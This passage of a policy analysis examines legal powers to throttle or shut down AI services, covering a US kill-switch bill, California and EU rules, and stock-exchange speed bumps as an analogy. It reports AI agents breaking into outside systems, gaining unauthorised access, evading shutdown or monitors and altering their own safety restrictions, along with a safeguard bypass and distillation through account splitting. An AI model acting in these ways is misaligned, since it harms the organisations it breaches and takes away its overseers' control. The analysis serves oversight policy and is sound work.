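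Volume matters even more for distillation, in which a rival developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Commerce might cite this risk to defend its claim that access is an export. If a useful copy requires 10 million answers, a rival with one account limited to 1,000 a day would need more than 27 years to collect them, but with 2,000 such accounts it would need only five days. Added latency would hardly matter, because the rival could send many questions at once.

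If the danger was one working exploit, a cap would have helped only against a bypass that takes many attempts. Anthropic's proposed scale for rating bypasses likewise gives a lower score for ease of attack to a bypass that needs many retries than to one that works on the first or second try.

Delay would not have helped with the suspected Chinese access, because a foreign intelligence service can tolerate a longer wait and make good use of a small allowance. Keeping such a service out requires checking who the customers are, and Anthropic could not even verify their nationality at short notice.

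Limiting one function comes closest to what officials wanted. Anthropic could have widened Fable 5's filters to catch nearly all work on software security, and sent those requests to Opus 4.8 while it trained the more precise classifier. Programmers would have faced far more false alarms, but people could have kept using Fable 5 for other work. It is unclear how quickly Anthropic could have done this, or whether the wider filters would have stopped a determined attacker.

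Sending requests to Opus 4.8 as a fallback withholds only what Fable 5 alone can do. This makes sense as protection against a worse bypass, but it would not stop anyone from obtaining the results in Amazon's report, because Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities. The suspension did not prevent this either, since Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout.

Staged access, by contrast, restricts who can use a model. Anthropic had released an earlier Mythos model this way in April, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Vetting users is a better defence against a hostile group than any delay, and access can widen as evidence comes in, much as a regulator would relax a growth cap. But everyone outside the group gets nothing. Commerce's list of 26 June contained only US organisations, so the restriction still shut out defenders in allied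 countries.

On 12 June, the most defensible brake for Fable 5 would probably have been a broad block on security work and a low limit per account until the repair was finished. Vetting suited Mythos 5 better because it had fewer safeguards and a short list of users. The block and limit would have left some risk that a hostile group got a few useful answers from Fable 5. Whether that risk justified cutting off every user depends on how much more help the group could have got from Fable 5 than from the models that were still available.

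## Bills and laws that would let a government slow an AI service

The US Commerce Department had to rely on poorly suited export rules to suspend Claude Fable 5. Six weeks later, on 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would give the government a more direct power. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, would require the largest AI companies to keep a working way to stop their models and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. The bill also mentions throttling.

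Two days before the bill's introduction, OpenAI had disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The breach began during an internal test and involved an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office wrote that the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents". But the bill text the office posted is stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, and it fits neither incident well.

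### Which companies and which incidents

The bill applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices. It covers companies that operate such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offer it to others through a hosted service or a programming interface, if they earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Secretary would have to update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and then every year.

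If the revenue test applies to each model separately, it would oddly exempt Fable 5 until at least 2027, because the model came out in June 2026 and earned nothing in 2025. If the test combines revenue from all of a company's large models, the bill covers a new model from its first day, and perhaps an unreleased one too. The text refers only to revenue from "such technology", which allows either reading. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill more narrowly, as covering only systems offered to third parties.

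The Secretary can issue an emergency order only after a "covered incident", which means that one of these things has happened outside structured testing:

- Someone or something has sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system has done something its developer or operator did not intend, and this has killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
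- The system has hidden a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system has pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill calls this a loss-of-control scenario, and its examples include a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains unauthorised access to its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

The bill's serious-harm requirement applies only to unintended conduct. An agent that switched off a safety setting without permission could trigger the emergency power even if no harm followed. Because the Secretary could act on such warning signs, the bill is more useful as a safety brake than its thresholds of 10 deaths and $100 million suggest.

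Misuse by people fits the bill's definition of a covered incident less easily. If a user tricks a model into writing code for a break-in, the developer did not intend it, but it would count as harmful conduct only if the result were deadly or very expensive. A lawyer might argue that the model was pursuing an unintended goal, but the bill's examples of lost control all describe systems that defy their developers or operators, not systems that follow the instructions of someone misusing them. Amazon's bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, which led to the June suspension, would therefore probably not have been a covered incident.

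The Hugging Face breach raises a different problem, because it began in a test. The bill defines red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, as taking place in a controlled environment. An agent that has broken into another company's computers has arguably left that environment. But the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, so OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was exempt. Congress could settle this by adding that the exemption ends once the system affects outsiders.

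### Where the idea of graduated corrections came from

The bill requires the Secretary to write rules on what companies must be able to do to their own systems. The Secretary must consider including a requirement for a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", in which the measures match how severe and immediate the risk is. Under such a framework, a company might slow inference, limit users' access or reduce the system's computing power. It might also disable one capability, suspend the system, shut it down, or move whatever depends on it to a backup or an earlier version.

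These throttles overlap with nearly all the forms of imposed delay. A limit on the inference rate could mean a longer wait for each answer or a ceiling on total output, and a limit on access could mean a cap per user or a halt to new customers. The Secretary would have to specify which kind of limit applies, because a company told only to reduce its "inference rate" could slow each answer but keep its total output up by processing more of them at once.

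The bill cites no sources, but its vocabulary almost certainly comes from *Deployment Corrections*, the 2023 framework by O'Brien, Ee and Williams. The framework sorts the ways to limit or withdraw a model into restrictions on users, frequency of access, capabilities and uses, with shutdown as the last resort. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeated the list and described it as a spectrum of measures that developers can combine as needed. The bill adds limits on computing power to the throttles on the 2023 list.

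O'Brien and colleagues wrote for companies that would restrain their own models. They wanted a range of mild measures partly so that companies would be more willing to act as a precaution. Much of their advice concerns preparation. They recommend that a company decide in advance what evidence will trigger each correction, and let software apply some corrections automatically where a failure could unfold faster than people can respond. They also recommend arranging fallbacks for customers who cannot safely lose the service, and writing contracts that permit the corrections.

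In one of their examples, somebody uses a model to design a dangerous new pathogen, and the company calls an emergency meeting. Only safety-critical customers keep the model, and everyone else goes back to the previous generation until the company has fixed the problem. A government could order the same restriction, but the company could carry it out quickly only if it already knew which customers were safety-critical and still had the older model ready to run.

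RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach across companies' published safety frameworks. The bill's rules could set such thresholds.

Such bills and laws could do little about open-weight models. O'Brien and colleagues considered their own measures largely unenforceable for these models. A company that hosts one can slow its own service, but not the copies others have downloaded. The bill requires the Secretary, when updating the definitions, to consider how companies release their weights, but it provides no way to restrain copies already in circulation.

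### The gap between the framework and the emergency order

The bill mentions throttling only among the measures that the Secretary must consider when writing the rules, and its clause on emergency orders refers to a different list. The text is therefore less definite than the sponsors' announcement, which implies that the bill requires companies to be able to throttle their systems and lets the government order a slowdown.

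| Measure | Must companies be able to do it? | Listed for emergency orders? |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle inference, access or computing power | Only if the Secretary's rules require it | No |
| Disable or restrict a capability | Only if the Secretary's rules require it | No |
| Move operations to a backup or earlier version | Only if the Secretary's rules require it | No |
| Suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use | Yes | Yes |
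| Stop inference, end user access or shut the system down | Yes | Yes |

This doesn't necessarily rule out an order to slow a service. The Secretary may order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of an incident, which "may include" the listed measures. The phrase "may include" normally introduces examples, not a complete list. It would also be strange if a Secretary who had to act proportionately could shut a service down but not slow it.

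A company could reply that the drafters deliberately left throttling out of the emergency clause, since they had mentioned it one page earlier. It could also make the more practical objection that it had never built the controls because no rule required them. Congress could remove the first objection by adding the graduated measures to the list for emergency orders, and the second by requiring companies to be able to throttle their services.

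Even without that change, the Secretary might get something close to a rate limit. The listed measures include suspending access for a "use pattern" that poses a risk of a covered incident or breaks the law or the terms of service. If the Secretary identified automated accounts sending more than 1,000 requests an hour as such a pattern, their operators would have to stay within that limit or lose access, while ordinary users would be unaffected. The Secretary would need evidence that the pattern was risky, which is a sensible requirement for a rate limit.

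The bill's graduated framework applies to a "credible risk" of an incident, but the Secretary can issue an order only after determining that an incident has occurred. Until then, the company decides whether to slow its system, although it has the most to lose from doing so. This matters most for misuse, because the first incident the bill covers may already be a disaster.

Waiting for the company's report could delay the brake by a further two weeks, because a company has 15 days from learning of an incident to report it. The Secretary may hear of the incident sooner from someone else.

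### Checking, contesting and ending an order

A company that receives an emergency order must preserve the system's weights and its records of operation. It must also tell users, as far as practicable, how the order may affect them, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. The Secretary then verifies compliance through an audit, the system's own data, an inspection or another forensic review, and reports to Congress on the incident and the measures ordered.

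A slowdown is harder to verify than a shutdown, which inspectors can check fairly easily by seeing whether the service still responds. If the Secretary orders a 30 percent cut in output, inspectors need to know how much the service produced before and after the order, across every product that uses the model. They also have to keep measuring, since a company can comply on the day of the audit and speed up the next day. The bill provides for verification once the company confirms that it has carried out the order, which suits a shutdown better than a limit that lasts for weeks.

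The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and the request is treated as refused if there is no answer by then. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. A request to reconsider does not suspend the order, so a company might spend a week under it even if its request succeeds. That is defensible for a safety brake, which would be useless if a company could postpone it by objecting. In June, when no comparable deadline for an answer applied, Anthropic waited 19 days to restore Fable 5.

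The bill's most serious omission is a way for an order to end. It sets no time limit, no review date and no test that a company can meet to have the order lifted. *Deployment Corrections* describes a better model from COVID-19 vaccine trials. A trial paused when a participant fell ill and the company or an independent safety board found this concerning. The board investigated and could recommend restarting, staying stopped, or restarting slowly with more testing, and regulators reviewed its advice. An AI service could similarly return at a tenth of its normal capacity, then at half, while investigators watched for the problem to recur. A slowdown may be more useful during this return than in the first hours of an emergency, because people will know more about the danger.

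### What disobedience would cost

The bill punishes companies with fines, and uses slowdowns and shutdowns only to contain danger. An emergency order does not require a violation. After giving a company notice and a chance for a hearing, the Secretary may fine it up to $2 million a day for breaking the bill's general requirements and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The Secretary must consider the company's culpability, record and efforts to comply, among other things.

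A very large company might still find it cheaper to disobey an order to shut down. If its service takes in more than $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year, shutting down would lose more revenue than the largest possible fine for staying open. A slowdown that cost a tenth of the revenue would exceed that fine only if the service took in more than $73 billion a year, so the same fine is a much stronger reason to obey a slowdown. This arithmetic leaves out the running costs that a closed service saves. The Secretary can also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court.

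A clause on minor defects weakens the threat. A violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovery. The clause makes sense for paperwork and small faults, but it applies to the whole section, so a company whose throttle failed during an emergency could argue that it had 30 days to make the repair.

### Supporters and prospects

Several AI safety campaign groups support the bill, including ControlAI, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI. Mark Beall, who heads the AI Policy Network, compares it to the brakes on a car and argues that companies able to stop their agents will deploy them faster and win more customers. Connor Leahy of ControlAI welcomes the power to shut systems down, but says that addressing the risk of extinction from superintelligent AI will take more work. Lieu's office also cites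 a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters wanted a guaranteed ability to shut such systems down.

The bill's supporters mostly discuss shutdown, and at least one expects the bill to give the government more power than it does. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation described the government as acting when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", but the emergency clause requires an incident. If supporters read the bill that way, Congress should probably rewrite the clause so that a credible risk is enough.

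In late November 2026 the bill was still before the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, the sponsors would have to introduce it again. On 18 November House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-highest post in the House. Democrats will control the House from January, so the bill may have a better chance if it is reintroduced.

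### California's emergency powers

California is considering a similar power. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom cited AI agents that had worked to defeat companies' security measures. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived the idea of a kill switch from a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. The state's Government Operations Agency then consulted four outside experts and published its recommendations on 18 November.

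The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises recommendations for state law. Companies would have to prepare layered and verified protocols for containing a dangerous model, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Independent testers would examine models during training and development as well as after release, so California could learn of dangers that the federal bill might miss in a model its developer was still testing. The recommendations have no force until the state turns them into law.

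California would also let companies contest corrective orders before they take effect. This is fairer than the federal procedure, but if an order to slow down counts as a corrective order, it may take effect too late in an emergency. Officials who need to act within hours will then only be able to order a shutdown. The state could solve this by letting officials impose a short slowdown immediately, perhaps for 72 hours, and hear the company's objections before extending it.

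The recommendations come closest to imposed delay on AI research, where California wants a standby power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Similarly, in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the research group IFP.

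Such a cap would limit a company's use of its own models without affecting its customers. It resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit, because the state could impose it before any harm occurred and revise it as evidence came in. The cap would have to cover the total computing power or output devoted to the research, since a company could offset a delay on each request by running more AI researchers in parallel. The state would also need information from inside the company to tell automated research from ordinary programming, and the company might move the work elsewhere.

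Congress may restrict what California can do. In its original form, the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that, according to a summary Trahan published on 19 November, the bill would instead preserve state laws that protect people better than the federal rules, though no new bill text had followed. Lieu also opposes preventing states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones.

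### Whether the EU can restrict a model by slowing it

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, which is already in force, allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to "restrict the making available on the market" of the model, or to withdraw or recall it. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine under Article 101.

Whether restricting a model includes throttling it depends partly on what "making available" means. According to Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, it means supplying a model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not customers pay. Reducing that supply seems to count as restricting it. On this reading, a ban on new customers or a monthly quota would clearly qualify, and a rate limit probably would. Added latency is the weakest case because customers still get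 everything they ask for, only later.

"Restriction" can also be read more narrowly, in light of the words next to it. Withdrawal and recall concern whether a model is on the market at all, so restriction might let the Commission confine a model to certain countries, customers or versions, but not slow it. The principle of proportionality favours the broader reading, since it would be odd if the Commission could recall a model but had no gentler way to limit it. The power has applied only since August 2026, and the courts have not settled the question.

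The Commission's safer legal route is to ask for measures to mitigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk from the most capable models that could affect the EU market or society at large. Throttling would easily count as such a measure. But the Commission must first evaluate the model and find a serious and substantiated concern, which takes time. The provider also has procedural rights under an EU regulation on market surveillance, according to the recital quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. Except in urgent cases, the provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond.

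A provider could also offer to slow its own service. Under Article 93, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may open a structured dialogue before the Commission requests a measure. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. A company facing a possible recall might well offer a rate limit on its riskiest service, and then nobody would need to decide what "restrict" means. This looks like the most likely way for the EU to impose a slowdown, although it depends on the company preferring a deal.

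The Commission has threatened restrictions but has not publicly imposed any so far. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic information requests about the Hugging Face breach and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) adds that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

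The EU may run into the same difficulty as the American bill. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test, and lawyers disagree. The Commission can restrict a model's supply to the market, but if the company has never sold the dangerous model, slowing the public service would not restrain it.

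## Speed bumps on stock exchanges

Some stock exchanges have deliberately slowed their own traders for more than a decade, and economists have measured the effects. A speed bump is a short fixed or random delay that an exchange applies to some or all of the messages it receives. It is part of the market's design rather than a penalty for breaking a rule, and the exchange usually hopes it will win customers from rivals. These results are still useful for thinking about AI services because they show who gains and who loses when a service slows some requests but not others.

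### How a fast trader profits from a stale price

A market maker is a trader that posts quotes, the prices at which it will buy and sell, and profits from the gap between them, called the spread. *Market Manipulation as a Security Problem* (Mavroudis, 2019) describes how faster traders exploit quotes that have just gone out of date, a practice known as sniping.

Suppose a market maker offers 1,000 shares at $10.00 on one exchange. At time zero, buyers on another exchange raise their bids to $10.02. The market maker's message to raise its quote takes 300 microseconds (millionths of a second) to arrive, but a trader with a better connection needs only 200. The trader buys the shares at $10.00, sells them at $10.02 and makes $20 at the market maker's expense. The table shows what a delay of 350 microseconds would do.

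| Who waits | Buy order takes effect | New quote takes effect | Who wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 microseconds | 300 microseconds | Fast trader |
| Everybody | 550 | 650 | Fast trader |
| Only the buyer | 550 | 300 | Market maker |

Delaying everybody equally does not change who wins this race. To protect the quote, the exchange has to exempt the message that updates it from the delay, and the delay has to be longer than the fast trader's lead, which is 100 microseconds here.

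Market makers lose money to sniping and recover it by charging all their customers a wider spread. The underlying problem is adverse selection, which means trading with people who know better where the price is heading. Fast traders also spend heavily on microwave links and other equipment to beat one another. A well-designed delay could reduce both costs. Some economists would go further and replace continuous trading with batch auctions, which collect orders for an interval and execute them together.

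### What IEX and TSX Alpha delay, and what they spare

IEX, an American stock exchange, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds, partly by sending them through 38 miles of coiled optical fibre. *IEX's Speed Bump and Its Effect on Adverse Selection* (Peng, Guo and Meng) explains that IEX needs about 300 microseconds to learn of a price change elsewhere and adjust its pegged orders, which automatically follow the best price on the market, and that it added 50 microseconds as a margin.

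IEX's delay applies to every trader, so people often call it symmetric, but IEX adjusts pegged orders itself without sending a message through the coil. This puts pegged orders in the position of the market maker in the last row of the table. Ordinary visible quotes are in the middle row, since their owners must update them through the same coil as everyone else. The distinction matters because hidden orders were involved in about 80 percent of IEX's trading in 2017, as *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) reports.

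The coil protects pegged orders from traders who react to a price change, but not from traders who predict one. IEX found that 3 percent of one type of pegged order traded just before an unfavourable price move in January 2014, rising to 11 percent in July. It responded with a statistical signal that counts how many other exchanges still show the best price. When the signal predicts a change, IEX restricts trading against some pegged orders for up to two milliseconds.

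TSX Alpha, a Canadian exchange, introduced a different delay on 21 September 2015. It holds most messages for a random one to three milliseconds. Orders that only post a new quote are exempt if they meet a minimum size, which ranged from 500 to 20,000 shares depending on the stock. Traders can also cancel these orders without delay. In return, they pay a higher fee.

| | IEX | TSX Alpha |
|---|---|---|
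| Length | 350 microseconds | 1 to 3 milliseconds |
| Fixed or random | Fixed | Random |
| What escapes the delay | The exchange's own adjustment of pegged orders | Posting and withdrawing large quotes |
| Who decides to move a spared order | The exchange, by a formula | The trader |

A random delay matters most to investors who want more shares than any one exchange offers. A broker normally sends their orders to several exchanges so that they arrive together, before anyone can react to the first purchase. The broker can allow for a fixed delay by sending the delayed order early. But because Alpha's delay is random, an order sent there two milliseconds early takes effect anywhere from one millisecond before the others to one millisecond after them. If it is late, market makers on Alpha can see the purchases elsewhere and withdraw their quotes.

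### Evidence from IEX

Edwin Hu, an economist then at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), studied IEX's 2016 conversion from a private trading venue into a national exchange. IEX moved stocks over in stages. Its *Updated Exchange Transition Plan and Test Opportunities* scheduled two symbols for 19 August, ten more from 24 August, then symbols from the end of the alphabet, and all the rest on 2 September. A company's place in the alphabet has little to do with how its shares trade, so Hu could compare stocks that had moved with those that had not.

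*Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery* (Hu, 2019) reports that trading costs fell on average, with the largest drop in stocks that IEX had already traded heavily. Adverse selection also fell. Price discovery, the process by which prices absorb new information, improved on average. In the stocks with the heaviest IEX trading, however, past returns became better predictors of future returns, which usually means that prices are absorbing news less efficiently.

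The comparison is clever, but it lasted only two weeks, and IEX had already used its delay as a private venue since 2013. The change in 2016 was that IEX's quotes gained legal protection, so other exchanges could no longer trade at a worse price while IEX displayed a better one. Hu emphasised this protection in an earlier version of the study, quoted in Markets Media's *SEC's Hu Says IEX Helps Market Quality*. Hu's results are therefore better evidence about connecting a slow exchange to a fast market than about adding a delay to an existing exchange.

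Peng and colleagues compared IEX with nine other major US exchanges in the first three months of 2017. IEX had some of the lowest adverse selection for shares of small and medium-sized companies. For shares of large companies, it did better than most of its rivals only over the first five seconds after a trade. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the delay from the effect of who chooses to trade on IEX.

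Speed bumps may also have a cost that spreads do not capture. *Order Protection through Delayed Messaging* (Aldrich and Friedman, 2018) models these delays mathematically and finds that they can lower transaction costs but typically raise queuing costs, the costs of waiting in line to trade.

### Two studies of TSX Alpha that disagree

Alpha's delay is harder to study because several things changed at once. On the day the delay began, Alpha also reversed its fees, paying traders who accepted quotes and charging those who posted them. Canada's order protection rule, which stops brokers from bypassing better prices, no longer covered Alpha. Its parent company also closed another exchange, TMX Select.

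Chen and colleagues compared trading in the ten weeks before and after the change and concluded that it made trading more expensive across the whole market. Anderson, Andrews and colleagues (2018), in *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges*, found no material harm. They compared Canadian stocks with 207 American ones of similar price and company size between July and December 2015, leaving out a month around the change. In the table, the effective spread is what traders actually pay, and a basis point is a hundredth of a percent.

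| | Chen and colleagues | Anderson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 232 | 240 |
| Data | Public records from four exchanges with over 90 percent of trading | Regulatory records from every Canadian venue, identifying trading desks |
| Effective spread | Up 0.17 cents a share | Down about 0.6 basis points, on weak evidence |
| Size | 17 percent more shares on offer at the best price | Average trade larger by 8.6 shares |
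| Other exchanges | Adverse selection up 0.21 to 0.31 cents a share | No consistent effect |

Part of the disagreement concerns small investors. Market makers like to trade with small investors, who rarely know where the price is heading. If Alpha attracted their orders and left better-informed traders to its competitors, market makers elsewhere would have to widen their spreads. Chen and colleagues inferred such a shift from the pattern of trades. Anderson and colleagues could identify small investors' orders more directly, and found that the share going to exchanges with conventional fees, apart from Alpha, rose from 68.6 to 76.3 percent. That counts against the theory that Alpha drew these orders away, although the closure of TMX Select probably explains some of the rise.

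The unit of measurement may explain more of the gap. Chen and colleagues found no significant widening of spreads in cheap, heavily quoted stocks. In expensive stocks with few shares on offer, quoted spreads widened by 0.36 to 0.49 cents more than in the others. On a $50 share, 0.4 cents is 0.8 basis points. Effective spreads in the other study averaged about 13.5 basis points and varied widely, so a change of that size could easily go undetected in an average over all stocks. General market conditions are a less likely explanation, because Chen and colleagues also compared the Canadian stocks with American ones and still found wider spreads in Canada.

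The evidence that market makers used their exemption to withdraw quotes is much stronger. Large orders that used up the best price could get about 85 percent of the shares displayed on Alpha before the change, but only 34 percent afterwards. Chen and colleagues checked whether the new fees were responsible by comparing Alpha with CX-2, a competitor with nearly identical fees and no delay. The share of quotes that vanished was only about 6 percentage points higher on Alpha than on CX-2 when Alpha had no exempt quotes on display, and the gap grew by another 59 points when it did.

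This helps explain why Alpha's delay could have worse effects than IEX's. IEX moves pegged orders by formula when the market price changes. On Alpha, market makers could watch an investor's purchases on other exchanges and then decide whether to honour the price they had displayed. A market maker who posts the best price alone is the first to trade and has no earlier purchases to learn from. Alpha's market makers therefore mostly matched prices available elsewhere, although the protection could in principle have led them to offer better ones. Alpha displayed the best price 36 percent of the time, down from 60 percent.

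### A laboratory test of spending on speed

Trading firms keep their spending on speed secret, so Khapko and Zoican (2019) used a laboratory experiment to test how that spending relates to delays, reported in *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* They recruited 56 management students at the University of Toronto and put most of them in groups of three. In each round, a computer offered an item worth 100 experimental coins for free. The student whose order arrived first won the coins, unless the computer had already withdrawn the offer, which it did after five seconds on average.

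Before each round, the students received 10 or 20 coins that they could keep or spend on speed. A student who spent nothing also needed five seconds on average. Spending everything reduced this to between half a second and two seconds, depending on the technology assigned to the group. Over 28 rounds, not counting four for practice, the experimenters varied the average delay between zero and five seconds, made it fixed or random, and applied it either to the students alone or to the computer as well.

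For a fixed delay of Δ seconds that spares the computer, a student's chance of winning is

e^(−Δ/5) × own speed ÷ total speed of the students and the computer

where speed is one divided by the average arrival time. The first factor is the chance that the computer has not withdrawn the offer by the time the delay ends. If the delay also applies to the computer, this factor disappears and the length of the delay no longer matters.

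Suppose all three students spend 10 coins to reduce their average time to two seconds. With no delay, each has a 29 percent chance of winning. A student who spent nothing against the same rivals would have a 14 percent chance, so spending the 10 coins raises a student's expected winnings by about 15 coins. If the students must wait five seconds and the computer doesn't have to, the same spending raises expected winnings by less than 6 coins, which is less than the student spent.

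The students behaved roughly as the formula predicts. They spent 75.0 percent of their coins on speed when there was no delay, and the following shares when there was one:

| | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|
| Students and computer wait | 75.1% | 71.1% |
| Only students wait | 60.3% | 58.7% |

The fall to 71.1 percent was too small to distinguish from chance. Delays that did not apply to the computer reduced spending by about a fifth, and lengthening a fixed delay of this kind by two seconds reduced it by roughly another 5 percentage points. Spending stayed well above zero because the students were still racing one another.

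Khapko and Zoican conclude that a regulator who wants to reduce spending on speed should choose a fairly long delay that exempts market makers. The experiment supports this, but every student in it was trying to snipe a mistaken price. On a real exchange, the delay also applies to investors such as pension funds, which may have lost from Alpha's delay. The students also had no other exchange to use, and they waited for seconds rather than fractions of a millisecond.

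### How traders adapt

Traders can respond to a delay by investing in a different kind of speed. Alpha's delay made speed less useful to buyers but more useful to market makers, who could use the exchange's exemption only if they noticed a trade elsewhere and withdrew their quotes within about a millisecond. According to Chen and colleagues, fast market makers earned 0.49 cents a share more than slow ones on CX-2 and 1.61 cents more on Alpha.

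Traders can also exploit a random delay by sending the same order many times and hoping that one copy gets a short wait. If delays are spread evenly between one and three milliseconds, a single order waits two milliseconds on average. The quickest of ten copies waits about 1.2 milliseconds on average, provided the exchange draws each delay separately. This is similar to account splitting on an AI service.

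Many traders left Alpha, and its market share fell from almost 15 percent to about 4 percent in the week after the change, then recovered to 8 or 9 percent by December. Some of those who stayed changed how they traded. Anderson and colleagues found that the institutional investors who used Alpha most sent fewer orders to several exchanges at once than lighter users did. The share of their orders that went through rose by 4.8 percentage points relative to the lighter users, but their effective spreads were 0.42 basis points worse. They may have accepted the worse spreads because building a large position in fewer trades is simpler and leaves less time for the price to move.

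### Who deserves an exemption?

Under the US order protection rule, other exchanges must respect a displayed price only if traders can get it immediately, and IEX's coil prevents literally immediate access. In 2016 the SEC decided that "immediate" allows a "de minimis" intentional delay, meaning one too short to impair fair and efficient access to the quote, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves IEX's Registration as National Securities Exchange, Updates Automated Trading Interpretation*. Markets Media reported that the SEC, when it proposed this reading, suggested that delays below one millisecond might qualify.

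The SEC was more cautious about delays that openly favour market makers. The Chicago Stock Exchange wanted to delay orders by 350 microseconds but exempt approved market makers, who would have had to meet stricter requirements for posting quotes. SEC staff approved the plan in October 2017, but the commissioners put it on hold about a week later. Cboe, a large exchange operator, sought approval in 2018 for a random delay of three to four milliseconds on orders that accept a quote. The SEC rejected a later version for Cboe's EDGA exchange in February 2020 because Cboe had not shown that the delay would avoid unfair discrimination between traders.

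Supporters of such exemptions argue that market makers who lose less to snipers can offer better prices to everyone. Opponents object that the exchange is selling an advantage to one group, and that the prices it displays may vanish when someone tries to trade at them. The objection is particularly strong if the law protects those prices, since brokers might then have to pursue quotes they cannot get. Canadian regulators avoided this problem by making Alpha give up its protected status before they approved its delay.

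In August 2020 the SEC approved a type of visible order that IEX automatically moves to a safer price when its signal predicts a price change. Any member of the exchange can use it. The trading firm Citadel Securities challenged the approval in court and lost in 2022. An automatic rule open to all members is easier to defend than a head start for selected firms, although people who try to trade at the old price may still miss it.

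### What carries over to AI services

A millisecond matters on an exchange because traders race to make the same trades, and a tiny lead decides who gets them. It makes no difference to somebody who uses an AI model to draft a report, but some uses of AI are also races. For example, an attacker may use a model to find a flaw in a program while a defender uses the same model to find and repair it. If both need the same number of calls to the model, an equal delay on each call does not change the attacker's lead.

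Exempting the defender from the delay could change the result, but only if the attacker's total delay exceeds their lead. Suppose the attacker is a day ahead and still needs 2,000 calls, each of which depends on the one before. Ten extra seconds per call would delay the attacker by less than six hours. The defender would catch up only if the delay exceeded 43 seconds per call. An attacker who could run the calls in parallel would hardly be slowed.

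An authority that slows an AI service therefore needs to decide the exemptions as carefully as the delay. If a provider had to slow its model for outside developers but not for its own coding assistant, customers would have a reason to switch to the assistant, and the provider might profit from the order. Exempting hospitals or vetted security teams is easier to justify, but the authority would have to check that they use the faster access as intended. It should also prefer a fixed delay to a random one, because a random delay would encourage users to send the same request many times and keep the first answer.

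## Trading in timed batches

An exchange that uses a speed bump to protect market makers has to decide whom to exempt from it. A batch auction avoids that choice, because all orders that arrive in the same interval execute together at one price. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) argued that exchanges should hold these auctions all day, for example every tenth of a second.

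### Why being first pays

Most exchanges process messages one at a time, in order of arrival, so even the smallest lead is enough to snipe a stale quote. Market makers lose money this way even when they are as fast as everyone else. Suppose ten firms are equally fast and one of them has a stale quote. That firm tries to withdraw the quote while the other nine try to trade against it, so it loses nine times out of ten.

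Budish and colleagues documented this with two investments that both follow the S&P 500 index of American shares: a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded on the stock exchanges. Their prices move together from minute to minute, but over a few milliseconds one can move before the other. A fast trader who sees the future rise can buy the fund before its price catches up. Budish and colleagues estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year. Between 2005 and 2011, as traders spent heavily on speed, the time a typical opportunity lasted fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit from each one hardly changed.

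### One auction, worked through

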